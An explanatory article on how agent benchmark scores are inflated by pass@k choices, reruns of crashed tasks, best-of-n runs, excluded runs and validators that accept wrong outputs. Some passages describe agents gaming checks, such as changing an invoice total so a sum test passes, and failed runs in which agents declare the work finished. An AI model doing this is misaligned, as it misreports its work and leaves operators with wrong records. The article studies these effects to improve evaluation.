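The main finding doesn't depend heavily on this formula, since outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall reliability score. However, most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three measures of resistance to disturbances, so those parts of the score had little room to rise. The finding holds for Princeton's composite score, but it doesn't show that the share of tasks agents get right every time has hardly grown.

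On Thinkingbox, that share has grown a lot between some model generations. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect record on 70 tasks and Opus 5 on 241, while pass@1 roughly doubled. GPT-6 Astra had a lower pass@1 than GPT-5.4 but a perfect record on 231 tasks, up from 128. Princeton's 15 models don't include Opus 5 or Astra, so the newest models may have broken the trend, but two models on one benchmark aren't enough to settle that.

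With only five runs per task, chance agreement inflates Princeton's score. An agent with a 50% chance of succeeding at every task should score 0, but over five runs it would average 0.2.

Anyone comparing published consistency scores should also check which formula produced them. A March 2026 copy of Princeton's *Methodology* page still gives an earlier version, which divides the variance of the results by p(1 − p). This formula calculates the variance differently above and below the division line, so every task with mixed results scores 0, whether the agent succeeded in one run out of five or in three. It therefore only counts the tasks on which all runs had the same result. The current paper has the corrected formula and thanks four readers for spotting a mistake in the calculation.

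### Is pass@k "mostly bunk"?

In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that researchers should rarely use pass@k and should justify it every time they do. He calls the score "exponentially forgiving" because a large enough k makes any agent look good. His example is a 20-sided die that has to land on one particular number, which succeeds 5% of the time but has a pass@100 of 99.4%. He says people who use agents are much less forgiving and regard a tool that works once in ten tries as junk. They also give agents jobs with several steps and are happy only if every step works, so he considers pass^k the better measure.

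Anthropic takes a milder position and says the choice depends on the product. It recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that must be consistent, especially those that deal with customers. For coding, it says the first try often matters most, so pass@1 is the natural score.

The two disagree less than Brooker's title suggests. He accepts that repeated attempts are worthwhile when the task is simple, the evaluator is reliable and no person is waiting on each try, because the cost grows in proportion to the number of attempts while the chance of total failure shrinks exponentially. Both positions therefore allow pass@k when something can reliably pick out the successful attempt. Without a reliable check, an agent with a high pass@10 produces ten answers, and the user has to work out which, if any, is right. Brooker has the stronger argument about how researchers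 should report scores in general, because a benchmark's grader often has access to the correct final state and a deployed system usually doesn't.

With a large enough k, pass^k makes almost any agent look bad. An agent that succeeds on 99% of its attempts has a pass^100 of only 37%. For a customer who asks for one refund, the relevant score is pass@1. Milletarì and Kundu also treat single-attempt success as the central measure of practical performance. Pass^k is useful when an agent has to repeat the same job, such as producing a report every night. If a month's reports all have to be right, k should be about 30. Choosing k to match how people will use the agent makes both scores much less arbitrary.

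One success is enough for some uses. A mathematician may let a model try a proof hundreds of times if a proof-checking program can verify every step. The failed attempts cost money, but they don't make the successful proof any less valid.

Tests for dangerous capabilities are another case. A low average success rate at helping someone break into a computer network is not very reassuring, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. If a model succeeds on 3% of its attempts, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success, assuming that nobody detects the earlier failures and steps in.

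For such tests, pass@1 would understate the danger, but a pass@k estimated from too few runs can also give false reassurance. With the same 3% success rate, 20 test runs would produce no successes 54% of the time, and the estimate of pass@20 would then be zero. Milletarì and Kundu point out that repeated failures don't show that the true probability of success is zero. Even after 20 failures in 20 independent runs, a success rate as high as 14% per attempt remains plausible at the 95% confidence level.

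## How do retries get into published scores?

A researcher who has run every task several times must decide which results to include in the published score. Averaging all of them gives pass@1. Other choices give higher figures, and readers often can't tell which was used. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, complain that papers on agents too rarely state how many runs were used to calculate a pass@1 score.

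### Retrying with the correct answers at hand

If the test software uses a benchmark's correct answers to decide whether the agent should try again, the agent gets another attempt only when its previous answer was wrong.

In *Reflexion*, a well-known example from 2023, Shinn and colleagues had an agent write a short note after each failed attempt about what had gone wrong, then read its notes before trying again. In their question-answering tests, software checked each answer against the correct one and signalled to the agent when it had failed. Later that year, Huang and colleagues criticised this kind of test in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, finding that the reported gains depended on access to the correct answers. Without them, models that reviewed their own reasoning did no better than before and sometimes did worse, because they also changed correct answers.

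Telling a model to stop once its answer is correct can raise its score a lot, even if its retries are random guesses. Suppose a model gets 60% of a set of five-option questions right and, after each rejection, guesses at random among the options it hasn't tried. One retry raises its score to 70% on average, and four raise it to 100%, although the model knows no more about the subject than before. The signal also prevents the model from changing a correct answer to a wrong one.

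This kind of feedback is fair if the agent will also get it in real use. A programmer may well have tests that run after every attempt, but someone who asks a factual question usually has nothing to check the answer against.

Some benchmarks don't let agents retry until they succeed. *SWE-PolyVision* (2026), which tests agents on software repairs that involve several images, allows a retry only after a fault in the test equipment or a service it depends on, not after a wrong repair. In *CheckerBench* (2026), agents write programs that search other programs for defects. Each agent attempts all 300 tasks three times, and the published score is the average of the three runs, so a success in one run can't replace a failure in another.

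### Five attempts in one row of a table and one in the next

An agent can also make several attempts, choose one without seeing the correct answer, and submit it. The score is then a fair measure of the whole system. But if the same table lists a model that had only one attempt, readers may credit the agent's design for gains that came from the extra attempts.

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) compared elaborate coding agents with simple baselines, one of which reran the model whenever its program failed the example tests supplied with the problem. The baselines did about as well as the elaborate agents and cost much less.

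Bjarnason and colleagues at KTH Royal Institute of Technology have since measured how much allowing five attempts could raise scores on SWE-bench Verified. In each of this benchmark's 500 tasks, an agent must fix a reported problem in a real program, and automatic tests check the fix. The researchers tested three models whose weights anyone can download: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (the same model with extra training in coding) and Mistral's larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two harnesses, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Running each of the 12 combinations ten times on every task gave 60,000 attempts.

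DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved an average of 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt (pass@1), 52.9% in at least one of five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). A system that made five attempts and picked one at random would score 34.4% on average, while one that always recognised a correct attempt would score 52.9%. Real systems that choose among five attempts mostly score between the two, depending on how well they choose.

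The largest rise from pass@1 to pass@5 is 24.9 points, but the paper's introduction and conclusion describe this figure as the largest gap between the best and worst cases. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the gap between the best case (pass@5) and the worst case (pass^5) is 37.4 points.

The 24.9-point rise comes from Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature zero, where it solved 35.4% of the tasks per attempt and 60.3% with five attempts. In nano-agent, it solved 63.8% per attempt. A table that put the five-attempt score from R2E-Gym next to the single-attempt score from nano-agent would misleadingly make the two harnesses look almost equally good.

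*InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate and repair computer systems, gives every agent three attempts at each of 12 tasks. It reports the best score of the three separately from the mean and the per-attempt success rate.

### Rerunning the runs that crashed

Agents also crash, run out of time or stop without giving an answer, and researchers often run these cases again. Suppose an agent works through 100 tasks. It passes 60, fails 20 and crashes on 20 through its own fault, perhaps by using up all the memory. Its score is 60%. The researcher then reruns the crashed tasks until none crash. Each rerun has the same odds of passing, failing or crashing as the first run. The table shows the expected results.

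| | Tasks run | Pass | Fail | Crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First run | 100 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| First rerun | 20 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Second rerun | 4 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| After all reruns | | 75 | 25 | 0 |

The score has risen to 75% with no change to the agent. In general, an agent with a pass rate s and a crash rate c scores s / (1 − c). The rerun rule favours agents whose failures are easy to notice. Another agent that passed 60 tasks and got the other 40 wrong would stay at 60%, although a user would get the same number of finished tasks from both.

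In *HippoCamp*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe their rerun rule in detail. Their benchmark has 581 questions about the files on three simulated personal computers. They rerun a question if the agent gives an empty answer, if its output can't be turned into an answer, if a tool failure blocks access to a file, or if the run hits a hard time limit. Each rerun has the same environment and budget as the original run. They don't rerun wrong answers, which count as failures.

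Under the rule, the decision to rerun doesn't depend on the correct answers, which avoids the problem with *Reflexion*. But an empty answer, garbled output or a timeout can easily be the agent's own fault, and the rule doesn't limit the number of reruns.

The rule may have mattered most for ChatGPT Agent Mode, which had the best results. Yang and colleagues report that it often had to be rerun because its output was incomplete or lacked file references, though missing references aren't among the listed reasons for a rerun. It answered 62.8% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 48.2% for the runner-up, an agent based on GPT-5.2. If reruns had the same odds as first runs and the runner-up needed none, about 23% of Agent Mode's first runs would have to have broken down for reruns to explain its whole lead. The lead is probably real, but its size is less certain than it looks when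 scores are reported to a tenth of a percent.

Researchers want to compare agents, so there is a good case for repeating runs that crash for reasons unrelated to the agent. If an outage at the model provider crashed 6% of the runs of an agent that would otherwise score 60%, counting those runs as failures would lower its score to 56.4%. An equally capable agent tested after the outage would look 3.6 points better.

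It can be hard to say which crashes belong in this group. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports results for the same Claude model in the same harness with six different allowances of computing resources. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents work by typing commands. In the strictest setup, the system killed a run as soon as it went over the recommended amount, even briefly, and 5.8% of tasks ended in infrastructure errors. With no upper limit, 0.5% did, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

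Preventing crashes explains little of that gain. When Anthropic raised the limit to three times the recommended amount, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate changed no more than it could have by chance. Most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely cut errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4. With more memory, the agent could use approaches that were previously impossible, such as installing very large software packages.

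The 100-task example assumes that crashed tasks, when rerun, pass at the same rate as the others, which is probably too high. If the tasks that crash are harder than average and only a quarter of them eventually pass, reruns raise the score from 60% to 65%, not to 75%.

It can be hard to tell whether the agent or the infrastructure caused a failure. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to fit a statistical model to some data. Some language models start by installing a full set of data-science packages, and under a tight memory limit they run out of memory before writing any code for the task. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. A researcher could treat running out of memory as an infrastructure fault and rerun the task, or treat it as the result of a poor choice by the agent and count it as a failure.

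Memory matters less on other benchmarks. Five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points on 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic still advises readers to distrust leaderboard differences of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups.

Recent benchmarks differ in how they distinguish a fault from a failure. Besides the four already introduced, the table includes *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a project that runs many agent benchmarks through shared software, and *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), which compares an existing harness with a modified one for agents that use a graphical interface.

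| Source | What leads to a rerun | What counts as a result | Safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues | Empty or unreadable answers, tool failures, hard timeouts | Wrong answers | Same environment and budget |
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | Provider outages, rate limits, failures to create the test environment | Agent timeouts, refusals, running out of room in the model's input | Rerun or manual audit of suspicious jobs |
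| *SWE-PolyVision* | Faults in the test software, model service or grader | Incorrect repairs | Both records stay in the archive |
| *CheckerBench* | Infrastructure failures, with at most two extra attempts | Refusals and errors in the agent's code | Published coverage |
| *GUI-HARVEST* | Startup failures, missing screenshots, grader failures | Valid runs that score zero | Rule set in advance and identical for both harnesses |
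| *InfraBench* | Faults before the agent starts work | Timeouts, abnormal exits, damage caused by the agent | Attempts too damaged to check score zero |

The rules differ most clearly on timeouts. Yang and colleagues would give an agent that runs out of time another attempt, while the Harbor-Index rule would count the timeout as a failure. If an agent often timed out, its two scores wouldn't be comparable even if the tasks were equally hard.

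*InfraBench* has the simplest rule to apply. An attempt counts once the agent has started work, so nobody has to decide who was to blame for a failure. This matters in a test where agents reconfigure servers and networks, because an agent could otherwise get a retry by breaking its own environment. But the rule may also lower an agent's score for faults it didn't cause.

### Leaving out runs without a grade

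A researcher could also drop the 20 crashed tasks from the example instead of rerunning them. The agent then has 60 passes out of 80 tasks, or 75%, which is the expected score from rerunning the crashed tasks with unchanged odds, but without any further runs. If the crashed tasks are harder than the rest, dropping them inflates the score more than rerunning them does. If only a quarter of them eventually pass, for example, rerunning them gives 65%, while dropping them still gives 75%.

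Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a restriction of this kind in *CliniCARE-Bench*. They tested 16 agent systems on 750 cases from hospital records, with questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%. A stricter score, which credits a correct verdict only if the agent took no prohibited shortcut to reach it, was 4.8 to 14.8 points lower than ordinary accuracy. This comparison covers only "report-present runs", in which the agent produced a report.

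The restriction makes sense for that comparison, because both scores should cover the same runs. But it would make an estimate of how many cases a hospital could hand over misleading, because someone still has to handle the cases that come back without a report. If a system produced no report for 5% of cases and was right on 76% of the others, it would be right on only 72% of all cases.

The grader can fail too. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that work in customer-management software, excludes tasks from the score when its automatic judge fails to grade them. This rule could hide many agent failures, but the paper reports that the judge produced a valid grade for all 555 tasks in each of the 16 published runs, so readers can tell that the rule didn't affect the results.

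When some grades are missing, a range is safer than a single score. With 60 passes, 20 failures and 20 unknown results, the true score lies between 60% (if every unknown result is a failure) and 80% (if every one is a pass). *CheckerBench* similarly reports incomplete sets of runs as gaps in coverage, keeping them in the list of tasks without counting them as failures.

### Publishing the best of several runs

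A researcher can also run the whole benchmark ten times and publish only the highest score. The agent attempted each task only once in that run, so the score looks like an ordinary pass@1.

The KTH study shows how much retrying could add to a score. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each combination of model, harness and temperature ten times without changing anything. The highest of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 points above the lowest, depending on the combination. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance of a run from the average, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

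If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best run would average about 2.3 points above the mean.

| Number of runs | Expected gain from publishing the best one |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 3 | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 2.8 points |

The assumption of a normal distribution seems adequate. Eleven of the study's 12 sets of runs passed a standard test for it, although the test isn't very sensitive with only ten runs per set. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym averaged 23.9%, and its best run scored 26.4%, 2.5 points higher.

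A gain of two points is enough to decide a close contest. Suppose two teams have equally good agents, but one publishes the best of ten runs and the other publishes its only run. Ignoring ties, the first team will publish the higher score 10 times out of 11, because each of the 11 runs is equally likely to score highest.

As in the Thinking Machines test, setting the temperature to zero doesn't make runs identical. In all six comparisons, the standard deviation at temperature zero was at least as high as at the normal setting. In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B differed slightly in wording after 93 tokens, which led one to put its fix in the wrong place while the other solved the task. Temperature zero can also make an agent worse, as when DeepSWE-preview's average in nano-agent fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

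Luck affects scores even when nobody picks the best run. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs of the same agent differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a researcher would need about nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, and 36 runs for a difference of 1 point. They studied three fairly modest models on one benchmark, so the exact numbers may not apply to the strongest agents or to longer tasks.

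Picking the best of the ten runs inflates the score, but averaging them makes it more accurate, because the random error falls from 1.5 points for a single run to about 0.5. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends collecting several answers to each question, averaging them, and publishing the standard error with the score.

No one knows how often researchers publish their best run. A single percentage doesn't show whether it came from the first run or the luckiest of several.

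### Recorded successes that don't repeat

Similar overall scores can hide changes on individual tasks, as they did in the two *ComponentBench* runs. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, went back to individual successes to see whether they held up. They applied four checks to each one:

- The benchmark's own grader gives a full pass when it runs again on the saved output.
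- The values in the answer can be traced to the agent's work or to material it was given, rather than made up.
- The agent made no seriously false claim about having completed the work.
- The result stays the same over five runs of the task.

Of 180 successes examined from five models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer version of the benchmark that Anthropic used, 68 (38%) were on tasks that the same model failed in at least one of the five runs. Only 76 (42%) passed all four checks.

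| Model | Recorded successes | Failed at least one of five runs | Passed all four checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 13 | 27 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 21 | 17 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 | 11 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 12 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 11 | 2 |

These successes weren't picked from several tries, because Sediqin and colleagues always used the run that started first as the recorded one. Some first-attempt successes are lucky, so repeat runs of the same tasks succeed less often. Some recorded failures are unlucky, so repeat runs of those tasks do better. On the researchers' other benchmark, the two effects almost cancelled out in the overall average. A pass@1 score can therefore be fair for the benchmark as a whole even though many of the individual successes behind it wouldn't repeat.

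On the other benchmark, a set of long professional tasks called Agents' Last Exam, only 19 of 84 successes (23%) passed all four checks. Instability was a smaller part of the problem. More often, the grader didn't confirm a full pass, or the researchers couldn't trace the answer to any work by the agent. Repetition still made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 in all five.

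Five runs give only a rough measure of stability. Sediqin and colleagues reported that Sonnet's results varied on 25% of the 87 tasks in one set of tests, and on 46% in a second set that used 50 of the same tasks with the same settings. They also exclude runs that they classify as infrastructure failures, and one sign they look for is that the agent used no tools. An agent that gave up immediately would also have used no tools, so the stability figures may leave out some of the agent's own failures.

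### What a score must state

A reader can work out what a published percentage means if the researcher states five things:

- **Attempts:** how many the agent had at each task, and how many times the researcher ran the whole benchmark.
- **Selection rule:** whether the score is an average, the first run, the best run or the result of a choice among attempts. If something chose among them, the reader needs to know whether it had access to the correct answers.
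- **Rerun rule:** which faults led to a rerun, how many reruns the rule allowed and how many took place. The researcher should set the rule before seeing any results and apply it to every agent.
- **Exclusions:** how many tasks or runs have no grade, and what the score would be if they all counted as failures.
- **Budget:** the time, tokens and computing resources for each attempt. For memory, Anthropic recommends stating both the guaranteed amount and the point at which the system kills the run.

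A full statement for the agent that crashed on 20 of its 100 tasks could fit in a few lines: "In a single run of the benchmark, the agent passed 60 of 100 tasks on the first attempt. After unlimited reruns of the 20 tasks on which it crashed, it had passed 75. We excluded no tasks. Each attempt had 30 minutes, a guaranteed 4 GB of memory and a hard memory limit of 12 GB."

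## What does a validation loop let through?

The invoice agent's 93.6% eventual success rate depends on the assumption that the validator catches every wrong record, but few real validators do. Most test something easy to check, such as whether a sum adds up, as a proxy for whether the agent did the job correctly. When a wrong output passes, which is called a false acceptance, the loop ends and the system records a success.

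Operators use five common kinds of validator, and wrong records can get past all of them:

| Kind of validator | What it checks on an invoice | A wrong record that passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Format | The software can read the record | One with invented amounts |
| Schema | Every field is present, with the right type and range | A total of €1,520 instead of €1,250 |
| Tests | The items add up to the total | The right amounts under the wrong supplier |
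| A model's judgment | A second model thinks the record matches the invoice | One with a mistake that the second model also makes |
| Final state of the database | The accounts contain the expected entries | One that matches a wrong expectation |

Format and schema checks test only the shape of the output. The example rule in Instructor's guide requires a price to be greater than 0, so it accepts €1,520 even if the invoice shows a different amount.

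Tests check more, but the error messages in a validation loop can also show the model how to pass them without correcting its mistake. Suppose an invoice lists items of €800 and €450 and a total of €1,250, and the agent misreads the second item as €540. The validator rejects the record and reports that the items add up to €1,340, not €1,250. The model can fix this by rereading the item, but it can also change the total to €1,340. The record would then be well formed and add up, but the second item and the total would both be wrong.

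The strictest of the five checks compares the final database with the correct one, but the firm wouldn't need the agent if it already had the right entries. The firm can check only parts of the result, such as whether the agent created exactly one entry and whether the supplier exists.

### Counting the false acceptances

Two numbers describe how good a validator is. Write s for the chance that it accepts a correct output and f for the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the agent succeeds with probability p, each attempt ends in one of three ways:

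- The validator accepts a correct output, with probability ps.
- The validator accepts a wrong output, with probability (1 − p)f.
- The validator rejects the output, and the agent tries again if the cap allows it.

Each new attempt has the same three probabilities, so the ratio of correct to wrong acceptances never changes. This gives:

share of accepted outputs that are correct = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

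The retry cap doesn't appear in the formula, so allowing more attempts produces more accepted outputs but doesn't make each one more likely to be correct. Iyengar (2026) proves the same result in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* and calls the share of accepted outputs that are correct the "precision ceiling", because the proportion of tasks done correctly can approach but never exceed it.

Suppose the firm's validator accepts every correct record (s = 1) but also accepts 20% of the wrong ones (f = 0.2). As before, the agent succeeds on 60% of its attempts and the cap is three. These are the expected results for 1,000 invoices, rounded to whole invoices:

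| Attempt | Invoices tried | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1,000 | 600 | 80 | 320 |
| Second | 320 | 192 | 26 | 102 |
| Third | 102 | 61 | 8 | 33 |
| Final result | | 853 | 114 | 33 |

85.3% of invoices are correct and 11.4% are wrong but counted as successes, so the dashboard shows a success rate of 96.7%. With a single attempt, 8% would have been wrong but counted as successes. The two retries added 253 correct entries and 34 wrong ones.

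The dashboard shows a higher success rate with the worse validator than with the perfect one, which gave 93.6%. If the firm loosened the check until it accepted half of all wrong records, the eventual success rate on the dashboard would rise to 99.2%, while the share of invoices entered correctly would fall to 74.4%. Without that loosening but with no cap on retries, which is Temporal's default, the system would eventually accept every invoice, and 11.8% of the entries would be wrong.

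The effect of a weak validator depends on the agent. The next table gives the share of accepted outputs that are correct when s = 1.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds (p) | f = 0.05 | f = 0.2 | f = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 89.6% | 68.2% | 46.2% |
| 0.6 | 96.8% | 88.2% | 75.0% |
| 0.9 | 99.4% | 97.8% | 94.7% |

Retries seem to help most when an agent is usually wrong, but such an agent also needs a stricter validator than one that is usually right. For 99% of accepted outputs to be correct, the validator can accept at most 1.5% of wrong outputs from an agent with p = 0.6, and at most 0.4% from an agent with p = 0.3.

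### Why later attempts are less trustworthy

So far every invoice has been equally hard. Now suppose half are easy for the agent (p = 0.9) and half are hard (p = 0.1). The validator still accepts all correct records and 20% of wrong ones.

| Attempt | Invoices tried | Share that are hard | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Accepted records that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
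| First | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 100 | 83% |
| Second | 400 | 90% | 72 | 66 | 52% |
| Third | 262 | 99% | 29 | 47 | 38% |

The agent gets most of the easy invoices right on the first attempt, and they leave the loop. Later attempts go almost entirely to hard invoices, on which the agent is usually wrong, so a much larger share of the records reaching the validator are wrong, and it accepts some of them. With mixed tasks, raising the cap from one attempt to three therefore lowers the share of accepted records that are correct from 83% to 74%, even though the agent and the validator are no worse on the third attempt than on the first. A dashboard that counts every success equally doesn't show this decline, but an operator could find it by auditing accepted records by attempt number.

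A third attempt adds 29 correct entries and 47 wrong ones, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong entry does. The firm should stop after two attempts if a wrong entry does as much harm as a correct one does good, and after one attempt if it does twice as much harm.

Real tasks often divide this way, as they did on the cockpit benchmark. In one set of results Iyengar analysed, a small Llama model succeeded on 27% of its attempts at 128 mathematics problems but almost never solved 44 of them.

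The decline can be less steep than in the example, which gives every invoice the same f. A task with a much weaker check than the others leaves the loop early because nearly any output passes. The remaining tasks then have stricter checks, which partly offsets their difficulty.

### Grading the same programs twice

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured false acceptance on real programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Resampling means giving a model the same request again in the hope that random variation produces a better output.

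Stroebl and colleagues used two benchmarks of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, which come with a few tests per task. Other researchers had added many more tests to both, creating HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the validator and the extended tests as the grader, so a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones was a false acceptance. For each model, they collected at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and at least 50 on MBPP+. After they removed tasks with faulty tests, 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 321 MBPP+ tasks remained.

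One task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's program picked out the positive numbers but also cut off their decimals, so 2.5 became 2. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. This relationship was nearly linear across several model families, from small open models to GPT-4o. Some weaker models' accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts, so no number of retries would let those models match one try by GPT-4o.

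The formula predicts part of this effect: with the same validator, a model with a lower p always has a larger share of wrong outputs among those accepted. The effect also came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct. Better tests for those tasks would have raised the ceiling considerably.

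Stroebl and colleagues then looked for the best number of attempts. They gave a correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty of between 0 and 8 for a wrong program that passed, and counted a task with no accepted program as 0. They assumed that computing was free. The best number was often below ten. With a penalty of 4, it was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the main comparison. If the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero, meaning that it was better not to use the model for the task.

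The calculation treats only the computing as free. If wrong programs also did no harm, an extra attempt could only help, and there would be no reason to stop. For the Code Llama and Command families, the best number of attempts was much higher when wrong programs did little harm, and the researchers could find no intuitive reason for the difference. They also included no penalty for leaving a task undone, so a firm that loses money on every unprocessed invoice would want to make more attempts than their calculation suggests.

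They attribute the low numbers to the mix of easy and hard tasks. Their model is like the invoice example, but with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. In it, 58% of tasks are easy (p = 0.87), the rest are hard (p = 0.13), and the validator accepts all correct programs and a quarter of the wrong ones. Accepted first attempts are then correct 84% of the time, second attempts 58% and third attempts 42%. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best cap is two attempts.

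*AI Agents That Matter*, which Kapoor co-wrote, made a case for simple reruns. The three researchers acknowledge that their findings weaken that case.

### Newer models and other validators

The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and its tasks are almost too easy for current ones. Li and colleagues ran HumanEval+ on eight models, most of them recent, and found single-attempt success rates between 90.7% and 95.2%. At those rates a loop seldom needs a retry and the ceiling is close to 100%, so repeating the experiment on the same tasks would reveal little. The formula still applies to the newest models on harder tasks, where they fail more often.

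Iyengar found that the validator's false-positive rate, the chance that it accepts a wrong output, rose with the model's ability on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and CodeContests (a harder set of competition problems), perhaps because stronger models make more plausible mistakes. This is compatible with the finding that weaker models produce more false acceptances, because weaker models also write more wrong programs. Suppose a weak model succeeds on 30% of its attempts and the validator accepts 10% of its wrong programs, while a strong model succeeds on 90% of its attempts and the validator accepts 30% of its wrong programs. Then 19% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. Upgrading the model should still reduce the number of wrong programs that are accepted, even though the validator catches a smaller fraction of the wrong programs.

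Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and left open what would happen if a model wrote them. Many deployed systems have only model-written tests. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a case where relying on such tests goes badly. They added one misleading sentence to a programming task but did not change the task itself or the hidden tests used for grading. A model then wrote 64 programs, and tests written from the same misleading description were used to choose which program to submit.

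On HumanEval+, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the largest open model in the study, submitted a correct program for 85.8% of tasks without the misleading sentence and 72.0% with it. With the sentence, the 64 programs included a correct one for 84.0% of tasks. So for 12% of tasks, a correct program was available but the tests selected a wrong one, because they rarely included the inputs that would have exposed the mistake. This error became less common when He and colleagues kept the same programs and removed the sentence only from the instructions for writing tests.

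The study used fairly old, mostly small models and planted the misleading sentence. It also chose among finished programs, whereas a validation loop would accept or reject each one in turn. But the same problem can arise in a loop. If the firm's instructions wrongly state that all supplier prices include tax, the model that reads the invoice and the model that checks the record may both apply the rule. If they do, f is close to 1 for that mistake, however good the checker is at spotting others.

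Adding judges helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of eight model judges. A majority vote can even make results worse. Suppose 30% of wrong answers are plausible enough to pass a judge 80% of the time, the others never pass, and correct answers pass 95% of the time. One judge accepts 24% of wrong answers. A majority of three accepts 26.9%, because a plausible wrong answer usually passes at least two of them. The majority also accepts slightly more correct answers, but for an agent with p = 0.5, the share of accepted answers that are correct still drops from 79.8% to 78.7%, while the firm pays for three judges instead of one. According to Iyengar, voting among real judges also made results worse on MATH-500, but not on GPQA, a set of science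 questions.

False acceptances can occasionally help. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) considers a method that retries each problem until the validator accepts an answer, with a fixed number of attempts shared across many problems. At intermediate budgets, this method correctly solved more problems when the validator sometimes accepted wrong answers, because those mistakes ended hopeless retries early and left more attempts for problems the model could solve. That makes sense in a contest that counts only correct answers, but the wrong answers would still end up in the accounts.

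### Validators that never accept a wrong answer

If f is zero, every accepted output is correct, however low p is, so the ceiling disappears. Such a validator is called sound. The main example is a proof checker for mathematics. Stroebl and colleagues accept this exception. A sound validator may reject some correct proofs, for example by running out of time, but this only adds attempts.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) made the best-known case for heavy resampling. It showed that on tasks with automatic checks, including formal proofs, small models given many attempts could outperform a much stronger model given one. On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of repairs to real software, an open model from DeepSeek solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%.

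The argument holds for proofs. The 56% figure is less certain because the benchmark used the same tests to accept repairs and to grade them. A wrong repair that passed would count as correct, and the error wouldn't be visible in the result. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would also have missed the gap they measured if they had used the original tests for both purposes.

Brown and colleagues reported faults in the tests. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the same repair could pass on one run of the tests and fail on another. In CodeContests, 35 of 122 problems had tests that rejected at least one solution listed as correct. Some tests accepted only one particular output although the problem allowed several. In a validation loop, a check that rejects correct work can waste attempts, and if it rejects every correct output for a task, the loop can only succeed with a wrong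 one.

Sound validators are also scarce. Stroebl and colleagues list 20 papers that used verification. Eight had a sound validator, and all eight used proof checkers for mathematics. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls a perfect, general verifier "the rare exception rather than the rule". Even a proof checker establishes only that the proof fits the formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement matches what the user meant.

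### Failures that look finished

Much business work has no proof checker or tests, but a system can still easily check whether the agent finished, whether it did something and whether a tool reported an error. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs from 12 models on Thinkingbox-Bench, their benchmark of business tasks, to see how often they would pass checks like these.

| Sign that the work is complete | Failed runs that show it | Share of failed runs |
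| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent declares that it has finished and asks no question | 67,763 | 84.9% |
| It has also made a call that changes a record | 64,586 | 80.9% |
| The last tool response also contains no error | 53,697 | 67.2% |

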